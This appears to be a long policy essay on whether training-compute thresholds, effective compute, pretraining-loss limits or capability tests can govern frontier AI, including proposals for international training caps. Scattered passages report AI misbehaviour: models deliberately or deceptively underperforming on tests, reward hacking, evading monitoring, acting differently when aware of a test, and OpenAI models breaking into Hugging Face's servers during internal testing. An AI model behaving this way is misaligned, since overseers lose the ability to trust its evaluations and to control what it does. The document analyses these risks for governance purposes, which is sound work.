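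New York and Illinois would each have to pass their own amendments, and their first official reviews come later, in 2028 and 2029. If only California lowered its threshold to 10^25, a developer could owe a transparency report there and nothing in the other two states for the same model. Large developers would probably publish the report everywhere, since they gain nothing by withholding elsewhere what they have already posted online for California. But incident reports go confidentially to state officials, so incident reporting would still differ between states.

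## Replacing raw compute with other measures

A lower or indexed threshold still counts the operations in a single training run, and that count may soon give little information about the leading models. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP on one run, even without limiting its own research.

Regulators now use training compute to identify early which models deserve attention, and any replacement has to let them do the same. The table compares the main candidates on four questions.

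| Measure | Does it account for algorithmic progress? | Can a developer know it before training? | Can an outsider check it? | Can a developer game it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No | Yes, closely | Yes, from hardware records | With difficulty, if the counting rules are clear |
| Effective compute | Yes | Only as a forecast | Only with access to private data | Depends on the performance measure behind it |
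| Pretraining loss | For pretraining only | Only as a forecast | Only with access to the base model | Yes, though people disagree about how easily |
| Capability tests | Yes | No | Only with access to the finished model | Yes |
| Revenue or research spending | It does not depend on efficiency | Yes | Yes, from company accounts | With difficulty, if affiliates count |

### Effective compute as a legal trigger

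A law could set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP of effective compute, with August 2024 as the base date. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 actual operations would exceed the threshold if its methods were more than twice as efficient as those of August 2024. The number in the law could then stay the same for years, because the calculation of effective compute would account for gains in efficiency.

Somebody would have to measure that factor for each model. A regulator could choose a reference method, train a series of models with it and fit the scaling curve L = E + A × C^(−α). It would then measure the new model's loss, L, and solve for the compute that the reference method would have needed to reach it:

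effective compute = (A / (L − E))^(1/α)

The estimate of effective compute is very sensitive to the loss L because the exponent α is small. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* fitted A = 86.2, α = 0.093 and E = 1.9 to small Transformers. If that curve held at 10^25 FLOP, the loss would be about 2.31. A loss only 0.01 lower would mean about 30% more effective compute, and a loss 0.03 lower would mean more than twice as much. A slightly different test text could shift the loss by that amount and so decide whether the law applied.

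Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use effective compute yet. They point out that it is relative to a particular model and performance measure, as in "4× effective compute relative to GPT-4 test loss", and that researchers have not agreed on which measure to use. Loss changes smoothly with compute but is a weak indicator of real-world effects. Benchmark scores are more closely related to those effects, but they can jump suddenly, and developers can deliberately lower them. Researchers also disagree about whether to measure performance before or after fine-tuning and which prompting techniques to allow.

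Even if effective compute had an agreed definition, a regulator would need information that developers guard closely, and publishing the results could reveal a company's algorithmic progress to its competitors. Heim and Koessler also doubt that regulators have the necessary expertise. Estimates of algorithmic progress still differ several-fold, so the case against using effective compute in law remains strong. Heim and Koessler hope that standard methods could eventually make effective compute the "GDP per capita" of AI performance.

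### Effective compute in company safety policies

A company has fewer of these problems when it applies the measure to its own models, because it knows its own methods and can use the same loss test each time. If the estimate is somewhat wrong, the company runs a safety test a few weeks early or late.

Several developers therefore used multiples of effective compute to decide when to test. Early versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, called for an assessment when effective compute had grown fourfold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of December 2023 used a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 aimed for sixfold. Because these multiples do not measure gains from later fine-tuning, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also tested after a set number of months of fine-tuning progress.

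Suppose that a developer's training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, so its effective compute grows ninefold a year. If a fourfold increase in effective compute triggers testing, the developer would test about every 7.6 months (log 4 / log 9 of a year). It would test only about every 15 months if the trigger were a fourfold increase in raw compute instead.

Under Anthropic's earlier policy, capability tests determined which safeguards a model needed. If the model's capabilities were far enough below the danger thresholds, the existing safeguards were sufficient. Otherwise, the company had to introduce stricter ones before deploying it. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pausing development if it could not introduce adequate safeguards in time.

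The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Its thresholds describe capabilities, such as giving significant help with chemical or biological weapons to people with basic technical training. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that assess the overall danger of its models. It no longer promises to meet its industry-wide recommendations regardless of what competitors do.

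Effective compute now helps define one of the danger thresholds, the one for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if overall capabilities progress at least twice as fast as they otherwise would have and automation plausibly explains much of the speedup. In its example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, as described above. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two years of growth into one, so effective compute would have to grow 81-fold in a year.

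OpenAI's April 2025 revision also moved away from effective compute, tying assessments instead to events such as the planned release of a frontier model or a major change in how people can use an existing one. So both companies have turned toward judging capabilities and deployments directly, even though they have much better data on their own efficiency than any regulator does.

### Pachocki's common limits

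In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based mainly on pretraining loss. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage. Developers would promise not to cross a shared limit, based on perplexity "and other measurements", until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Pachocki wants a concrete milestone for this, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring (people or other models reading the reasoning that a model writes down). After reaching it, developers would agree on the next limit and milestone.

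Pachocki's limit would be much stricter than the compute thresholds in current laws. A developer that reached it would have to stop, whereas one that exceeds 10^25 FLOP in the EU takes on extra duties but can continue.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a starting date. But he expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68 on OpenAI's test, and OpenAI's best internal model had reached 0.732 in November, according to 机器之心. If loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate of 0.156 a year that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated, OpenAI will take two and a half months to get from 0.732 to 0.70, and four months to get to 0.68. The rate is uncertain, but developers who want a limit in that range have little time to agree on one.

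OpenAI's leaders have since taken up the idea. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to agree on limits for superintelligence, with safeguards in place before each step up.

Loss has advantages over compute as a measure. If better methods let a developer train a model that predicts text equally well with half the operations, the compute figure halves even though the model is just as capable at prediction, while its loss stays the same. According to 机器之心, Pachocki also argues that loss sums up a wide range of abilities in one number, does not reach a ceiling as quickly as benchmark scores, and may give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, which may bring its own risks.

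Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, grants much of this. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be, and considers it a far better guide to capability than total training compute. Kaplan thinks loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities, so a model with very low loss is unlikely to be weak. Low loss is therefore a useful early warning, but a model with higher loss may still be dangerous.

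### Comparing loss between developers

Anthropic's published losses run from 0.313 for Claude 1 in 2023 to 0.225 for its best internal model in November 2026. These losses cannot be meaningfully compared with OpenAI's because the two companies use different texts and units. A direct comparison would make Claude 1 look far better at prediction than OpenAI's newest model, which has a loss of 0.732.

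Loss per token depends partly on how a developer splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its average loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,040. The first divides the passage into 1,300 tokens, for a loss of 0.80 per token, and the second divides it into 1,700, for a loss of 0.61. If developers had to stop training once loss fell below 0.70 per token, only the second model's developer would have to stop.

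This part is easy to correct by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, which does not depend on the tokenizer:

loss per character = (loss per token × number of tokens) / number of characters

Several OpenAI employees replied that an adjustment would be simple and that the company had not yet proposed anything specific. The developers would still have to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a competent third party could put together a shared test set fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

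### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan's main objection is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that a limit based on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Any limit between 0.876 and 0.902 on OpenAI's scale would have done this. The relationship between loss and capability also changes over time. 机器之心 reports that METR found no acceleration in overall capability comparable to that in OpenAI's loss during 2026.

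Larsen and colleagues think developers may already be able to turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher through post-training alone. That AI could then help build stronger models despite a limit on pretraining. If they are right, a lasting slowdown would require limits on more than pretraining.

Kaplan also argues that a developer could make its pretraining loss look worse with almost no downside. It could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add a second training goal, or use a test formatted differently from its training data. Reinforcement learning could then produce an equally good final model. Customers do not pay for low pretraining loss, so raising it would not hurt the developer commercially. To score worse on general capability tests, the developer would have to sell a weaker product or misreport its results.

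Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a developer that builds a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its loss becomes infinite as soon as one appears in the test. Auditors would notice this trick, but to find subtler ones they might have to read the training code and data, and train the model a little further to bring out predictive ability that the developer had hidden. Some cases would be hard to judge even then, such as when a developer changes its training goal for good technical reasons and gets a higher loss as a side effect.

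Heim and Koessler, by contrast, rate loss as hard to circumvent, and Davidmanheim thinks it would be harder to game than most alternatives. Kaplan's examples are more convincing for a strict limit than for reporting alone, because a company that would otherwise have to stop training has a stronger reason to look for such tricks.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward heavier reinforcement learning on smaller base models. Kaplan considers this the more dangerous approach. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and a mistake in the reward for even one of them can teach a model to chase high scores by undesirable means. Kaplan argues that stronger base models are easier to align, citing an automated audit of four models that went through the same training after pretraining. Lower audit scores mean less misaligned behavior.

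| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it might be taking a test, which may be why it behaved better. The evidence covers four models from one company, so it cannot separate the effect of test awareness from that of a stronger base model. It also doesn't show what happens when a developer uses much more reinforcement learning on a small model, the case that worries Kaplan.

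An opposing risk is that models become harder to monitor. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan acknowledges this but expects the monitoring models to improve too. Neither side has measured both risks well enough to show which is larger.

A limit on loss also leaves developers free to keep improving their algorithms. Larsen and colleagues warn that unused methods would pile up, and that capabilities could then jump quickly if a developer broke the agreement or someone stole the methods. They still support Pachocki's proposal because any delay gives researchers more time for safety work, but they would prefer to restrict research on pretraining algorithms too.

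### Capability tests

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning but rely more on what the finished model can do. The proposal combines an index of general capability, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. A capability test captures gains from better algorithms, better data and reinforcement learning, so it does not become outdated as training gets more efficient. It may still need revision when society's defences change.

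A drawback of testing is that developers can do it only once a model is at least partly trained, and the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's servers were still in internal testing. Forecasts could help if they were accurate enough. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) compares six ways to predict how well AI agents will do on benchmarks. Some methods predict scores directly from compute or release date, while others first predict a general measure of ability. A regulator can use a forecast based on release date to estimate roughly when the best models will reach a certain score, but a developer cannot use it to determine whether its own next model will reach that score.

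Tests can also miss capabilities. Heim and Koessler point out that small changes in a prompt can greatly change the result, and it is very hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. A developer can choose favourable tests or train its model to underperform, and a deceptive model might underperform without anyone telling it to. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, concluded in a call for proposals that capability evaluations were not on track for their planned role in governance.

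A single index would still need common testing standards. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index relies mostly on internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. A law using such an index would need an independent body to choose the tests and run them the same way for every developer.

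Evaluators' access to models matters as much as the choice of tests. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's and could examine models before release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested that developers wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. The delay would solve part of the timing problem, because evaluators could finish their work before the model helped build its successor.

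### Revenue and research spending

Legislators can also choose which companies to cover and then apply the law's duties to all of those companies' advanced models. If coverage depends on revenue or research spending, which appear in company accounts, a developer knows before training whether it is covered, and an auditor can check. A company could split into smaller units to avoid coverage, but the American state laws already prevent this for revenue by including affiliates' revenue in the total.

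Given what Anthropic has disclosed about its methods, research spending is a more suitable measure than the compute used in one training run. If a developer uses most of its computing capacity on experiments, and the resulting methods make its final training run small, its research budget still shows the scale of the effort. Anthropic's June framework includes a test based on research spending, but accountants would need rules for separating AI research from other work, which is difficult in a company that also makes phones or runs a search engine.

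Small companies can also build dangerous models, and a start-up may release one long before its revenue reaches $500 million. Measures of company size therefore work best for deciding how much a company must do, because a large company can afford more extensive testing.

### A frontier model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the model performs as well as the best models of the day, and the developer has never trained a larger one. The run costs perhaps $1.5 million to $10 million at current prices, so a large laboratory or a start-up could pay for it.

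Existing laws and most proposals could fail to cover the model. It falls below the compute threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so the provider or the Commission would have to recognize its high-impact capabilities. It is also far below the threshold in the American state laws. Anthropic's proposal would not cover it even if the developer met the size test, because the proposal also requires 10^25 FLOP of training compute.

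The word "and" makes a rule narrower with every test that legislators add. To catch efficient models, they would have to join the tests with "or", and use cheap measures to decide who must take the expensive ones. Heim and Koessler favor combining compute with capability tests in this way. One possible rule would have three parts:

- Every developer registers general-purpose training runs above 10^24 FLOP before they start.
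- Every registered model takes a short standard capability test before release. Developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research must also report pretraining loss on a shared test set and let outside evaluators examine the model before internal use.
- The full safety duties apply to any model that either exceeds 10^25 FLOP or scores close to the best models on the capability test.

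| Stage | Large laboratory | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Registers the run | Registers the run |
| After pretraining | Reports loss, and an unusually low figure prompts early tests | No further duty |
| After reinforcement learning | Outside evaluators test the model before internal use | Takes the standard test before release |
| After a frontier-level score | Full duties | Full duties |

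If the laboratory's model is strong because of better pretraining, the first sign will be its loss. Its loss may look ordinary if the strength comes from reinforcement learning, so the capability test is needed to detect it. In either case, the developer cannot avoid the full duties by citing low training compute.

The rule works less well for the start-up because nobody examines its model until shortly before release. The rule could miss an accident during internal testing, and a dishonest developer might train the model to fail the test. Legislators could add random inspections, but this would mean more paperwork for small companies. About 80 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, few enough for a regulator to give each a short test but too many to investigate fully.

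The registration threshold would also become outdated because it still counts raw compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a developer could match the model in this example with less than 10^24 FLOP after about 18 months.

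## International limits on training when less compute is enough

A government that doubts training compute is a reliable indicator of a model's danger can require its own developers to report their training losses or submit their models for testing. It cannot require this of developers in a rival country, and it has little reason to trust what that country reports. An agreement between states to limit training therefore has to restrict something that each side can check for itself.

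Chips are the best thing to monitor when verifying an international limit on training. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising areas for verification, partly because developers of frontier AI need it. Large data centres take up land and use a lot of electricity, and their chips come from a short supply chain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft by researchers at MIRI, estimates that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors in AI chips. By contrast, a better training algorithm may be only a few pages of code, which has no visible location and can be emailed to another country.

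Scher and colleagues point out that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. An agreement on AI training has the further problem that the training it bans needs fewer chips every year.

### How many chips inspectors must find

At 40% of its rated speed, an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The length of a training run is then:

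training time in seconds = FLOP / (number of chips × 4 × 10^14)

A run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips takes about 29 days. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 36 days on eight chips, which fit in a single server. In the table, every run takes 29 days. The table also includes Scher and colleagues' view of how easily authorities could find a site of each size.

| Training compute | H100s needed for 29 days | Could authorities find the site? |
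|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 | Yes, easily |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 | Probably |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 | Unclear |
| 10^23 FLOP | 100 | Difficult around this size and below |
| 10^22 FLOP | 10 | Very difficult |

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given performance falls tenfold, or one row in the table, every 2.1 years. By early 2031, training a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would need only 1,000 chips for a month. At the sixfold rate estimated from benchmark scores, that would be true by mid-2029. Newer chips are faster, so even fewer would be enough.

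When training needs fewer chips, more buildings could house it. The draft agreement allows at most 20 surprise inspections a year in any one country, unless the agreement's governing council changes the limit. That may be enough when inspectors are looking for sites with 10,000 chips, but not when they have to consider every building that could hold a hundred.

### Proposals for a falling ceiling

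In the *Time* essay *The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough* (also published online as *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*), Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) called for an indefinite worldwide shutdown of large training runs. He wanted governments to set a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use for training and "move it downward over the coming years" as algorithms improved. He did not specify the initial ceiling or how fast it should fall.

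Scher and colleagues propose an international agreement to prevent the creation of superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely, which might take decades. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeated the proposal in May 2026. The agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. It includes the second limit because 50 to 100 models had already exceeded the main ceiling by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them.

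A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit its code, data and compute estimate in advance. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. MIRI argues that the agreement could work even if some countries stayed out, provided its members controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access.

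The chip limit supports the FLOP limits by making large runs on unmonitored hardware too slow. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic at half their rated speed, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

Lowering the ceiling would require a decision. A technical body would test models from monitored training runs to learn what current methods can achieve, and then propose new limits. If waiting would create a security risk, its director-general could immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the chip limit and the boundaries of restricted research. These changes would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved them. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. The council would also have to agree unanimously on amendments to the main text, and would hold a review conference every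 three years.

This procedure is much faster than a delegated act in the EU or a new statute in California, but either of the two powers could keep an outdated ceiling in place. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP partly to leave a buffer against algorithmic progress. That ceiling was slightly below the training compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The buffer is thin, because DeepSeek released the model in December 2024, and if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a developer could match it in December 2026 with about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of the ceiling.

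The chip limit can be lowered even less. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, keeping a fixed capability two years out of reach of unmonitored hardware would require lowering the limit from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues consider a reduction to eight possible, but they chose 16 partly because lower limits are increasingly hard to enforce. They also warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think it would be wrong to monitor those even if governments could. Lowering the limit therefore gains only a few years unless algorithmic progress slows.

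### Whether compute caps would slow research

Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so a cap on compute might slow algorithmic progress even without a ban on research. Barnett (2025) investigated this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* by examining how much compute past innovations had required. Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft agreement, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, including those carried over from earlier models in each family.

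For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the compute of every model trained for it, then added up the results. Barnett also recorded the hardware's capacity where the paper gave enough information. The table groups all 36 innovations by the operations used. They range from ways of splitting text into tokens to ways of spreading one training run across thousands of chips.

| FLOP used in development | Innovations |
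|---|---|
| Negligible (9) | SentencePiece; warp specialization; sequence parallelism with selective recomputation; ZeRO; ZeRO-Offload; PTD-P; breadth-first pipeline parallelism; fully sharded data parallelism; a later form of pipeline parallelism |
| Under 10^20 (5) | Memory-efficient attention (1.95 × 10^18); byte-pair encoding (9.00 × 10^18); AdamW (1.76 × 10^19); Transformer (4.00 × 10^19); rotary encoding (9.62 × 10^19) |
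| 10^20 to 10^21 (4) | RMSNorm (1.37 × 10^20); SwiGLU (5.56 × 10^20); FlashAttention (6.22 × 10^20); context parallelism (9.65 × 10^20) |
| 10^21 to 10^22 (6) | LLM.int8() (1.39 × 10^21); GPipe (1.85 × 10^21); grouped-query attention (1.91 × 10^21); line-level de-duplication (2.76 × 10^21); load balancing without an auxiliary loss (2.76 × 10^21); 8-bit number formats (5.51 × 10^21) |
| 10^22 to 10^23 (5) | Higher base frequency for rotary encoding (1.01 × 10^22); fill-in-the-middle training (6.55 × 10^22); Llama 3 scaling laws (6.60 × 10^22); tensor parallelism (6.98 × 10^22); DeepSeek's validation of fill-in-the-middle (8.64 × 10^22) |
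| Over 10^23 (7) | Chinchilla scaling laws (1.05 × 10^23); FP8-LM (1.08 × 10^23); DeepSeekMoE (1.19 × 10^23); final training on high-quality data (1.25 × 10^23); multi-head latent attention (1.56 × 10^23); DeepSeek's multi-token prediction (1.74 × 10^23); the original multi-token prediction (3.85 × 10^23) |

Barnett finds that half of the algorithmic innovations studied took less than 10^21 FLOP to develop. A cap equal to GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out only about half of them, and so would a cap of eight H100s. The experiments behind the Transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which eight H100s could perform in about three and a half hours. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. American export controls on chips are also unlikely to do so, because rival countries already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

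The catalogue also supports a somewhat more favorable view of caps. Barnett marks 13 of the innovations as mathematically equivalent to older methods. Most of these, like FlashAttention, save time or memory rather than operations, so they matter little for a limit that counts FLOP. Of the other 23, only seven took less than 10^21 FLOP. A strict cap might therefore have blocked most of the innovations that help a developer stay under a compute threshold. However, it would not have blocked the Transformer, which accounts for most of the gain measured in the controlled experiments.

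The result for the eight-chip cap is less certain, because the catalogue has hardware figures for only 23 innovations, 13 of which used less capacity than eight H100s. Nearly all the innovations without a figure used more than 2 × 10^21 FLOP, so including them might lower the share that fits under the cap. But a hardware cap limits how fast researchers work more than how much they can do in total. Eight H100s can perform about 10^23 FLOP in a year, and 29 of the 36 innovations used less than that. More time would not help researchers who need thousands of chips at once to test ways of coordinating them.

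Barnett lists several reasons why the true compute requirements may differ from the estimates. Published papers leave out most failed experiments, and later researchers may need much more compute to confirm that a method works at scale. The catalogue also excludes closed models and everything after pretraining. Five of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek's model are DeepSeek's own, which may reflect companies' tendency to cite their own work. But the researchers behind these innovations had plenty of compute and little reason to economize. Under a cap, they could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for methods suited to small training runs.

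The number of innovations that could have been developed under a compute cap also does not measure how much the cap would delay research. A laboratory with eight chips might be able to run the experiment that led to the Transformer, but it could test far fewer competing ideas in a year than it could with more chips. Caps could therefore slow research considerably without making any particular discovery impossible, but nobody has measured the size of this effect.

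Compute caps may become more effective over time. Among innovations that used more than negligible compute, the number of operations required grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). The hardware capacity required grew 2.1-fold a year, much faster than the price of computing fell. If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Caps at those levels might then slow progress, although developers trained frontier models in 2025 with 10 to 100 times those amounts.

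### Restricting research on algorithms

The draft agreement lets anyone use up to 16 H100s without monitoring. Even a cap of 8 would have allowed about half of the innovations Barnett studied, so the agreement restricts research directly. The restrictions cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and more efficient AI chips and ways to make them. An international body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. Member states could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

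Inspectors would also check that every monitored training run used only methods on an approved list. An unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done banned research. To check this, inspectors would need to see the code, not just count operations. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* similarly argues that verifying a model's total training compute alone is not enough.

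Governments would have to keep track of people to verify the research ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, probably a few hundred of them critical to frontier development. Governments could interview them, follow where they work, place auditors in high-risk organizations and protect whistleblowers. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics of the field. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large illegal project, but acknowledge that a few researchers using ordinary hardware would be harder to detect.

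Scher and colleagues' main precedent for restricting information is American nuclear secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private company produced it, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates free speech. A similar rule for AI would affect far more civilian research. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they defend their proposed restrictions only as necessary to prevent superintelligence.

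A ban on algorithmic research could help even if some research continued. If it reduced algorithmic progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, a tenfold fall in the compute needed for a given performance would take 5.7 years instead of 2.1. Inspectors would have more time to improve their methods, and the parties would not have to lower the compute ceiling as often.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2040* in July 2026. In the scenario's recommended course, Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies can still study new algorithms but must publish them, and the participating countries decide which ones are too dangerous to use.

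Plan A does not have a falling compute ceiling. It allows total production of robots and computing hardware to grow fourfold a year, according to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review that quotes the scenario. *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post, explains that algorithms spread to secret projects but compute does not. It therefore favors getting most progress in monitored projects from more compute, which a secret project cannot copy.

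Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, report that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. The follow-up post cites an estimate that a secret Chinese project could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute by the start of the deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate, before accounting for later detection, is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. At the rate used above, those chips would perform 10^26 FLOP in about two days. The safety of Plan A thus depends on secret projects falling far behind the monitored ones, even if they can train a model like those of 2026.

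Plan A is meant to preserve what Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect for monitored developers, while limiting the access effect for everyone else. A fixed ceiling would stop legal developers from advancing at all, while better algorithms kept bringing violators closer to their level. Plan A lets monitored developers advance and use their stronger models for defence, but it also lets the world accumulate much more hardware.

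Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* criticizes this accumulation. As with a limit on loss, unused algorithms would pile up, but here anyone who broke the deal could also run them on a huge stock of chips. The group's follow-up post therefore considers a version of the deal that restricts compute more and algorithms less, which the group thinks would be easier to enforce. A supporter of this version estimated in the discussion of *AI 2040* that it could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Barnett's results cast some doubt on that estimate, because even very strict caps would have allowed many innovations.

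Another critic in the same discussion wanted to ban publication, arguing that if researchers can share ideas freely, they will probably find an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. One reply was that secrecy would not solve the problem if the American and Chinese governments both had such an algorithm, since each could use it without the other's knowledge. Kokotajlo added that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI.

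### The December 2026 dispute

McCandlish's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train started a dispute about all such agreements. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called it really bad news for most proposals that rely on compute verification. According to backslashN, Anthropic has clarified that its figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. Plan A assumes that publishing algorithms is safe because inspectors will monitor every cluster large enough to make dangerous use of them. backslashN fears that smaller, unmonitored clusters may already be large enough for this, or may soon be.

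Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded more narrowly that a pause under Plan A could not last as long as expected, because secret projects would need less compute than the plan assumed and algorithmic advances seemed easier to find. Plan A also requires developers to publish those advances, so secret projects would get them too.

Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that the answer depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. Anthropic's statement covers most but not all of its released models, and the strongest, such as Fable, may have taken more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods developed since then are three times as efficient. On those assumptions, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large pretraining run will use about 1.5 × 10^27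 FLOP. These figures are guesses based partly on prices and hardware.

Nesov is right that the disclosure does not hide frontier training from inspectors today. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs 100,000 H100s for a month, and one of 10^25 needs 10,000. Authorities could probably find either cluster. But a threefold difference in compute gains little time. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the compute needed to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP falls to the draft agreement's ceiling of 10^24 in 4.2 years. Starting from 3 × 10^26 adds one year. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, the fall takes 2.6 years from 10^26 and 3.2 years from 3 × 10^26.

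The reply is stronger if the capabilities an agreement is meant to prevent lie well beyond current models. If superintelligence took 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, and algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, it would take 8.4 years for the requirement to fall to 10^24. Nobody knows the actual requirement, and efficiency may not keep improving at a steady rate. Scher and colleagues also warn that limits on training would no longer be enough once an existing model could do much of the work of AI research, because it could find algorithms that make up for the missing hardware. Governments would then also have to control how people use trained models, which would require more intrusive inspections than a limit on new training runs.
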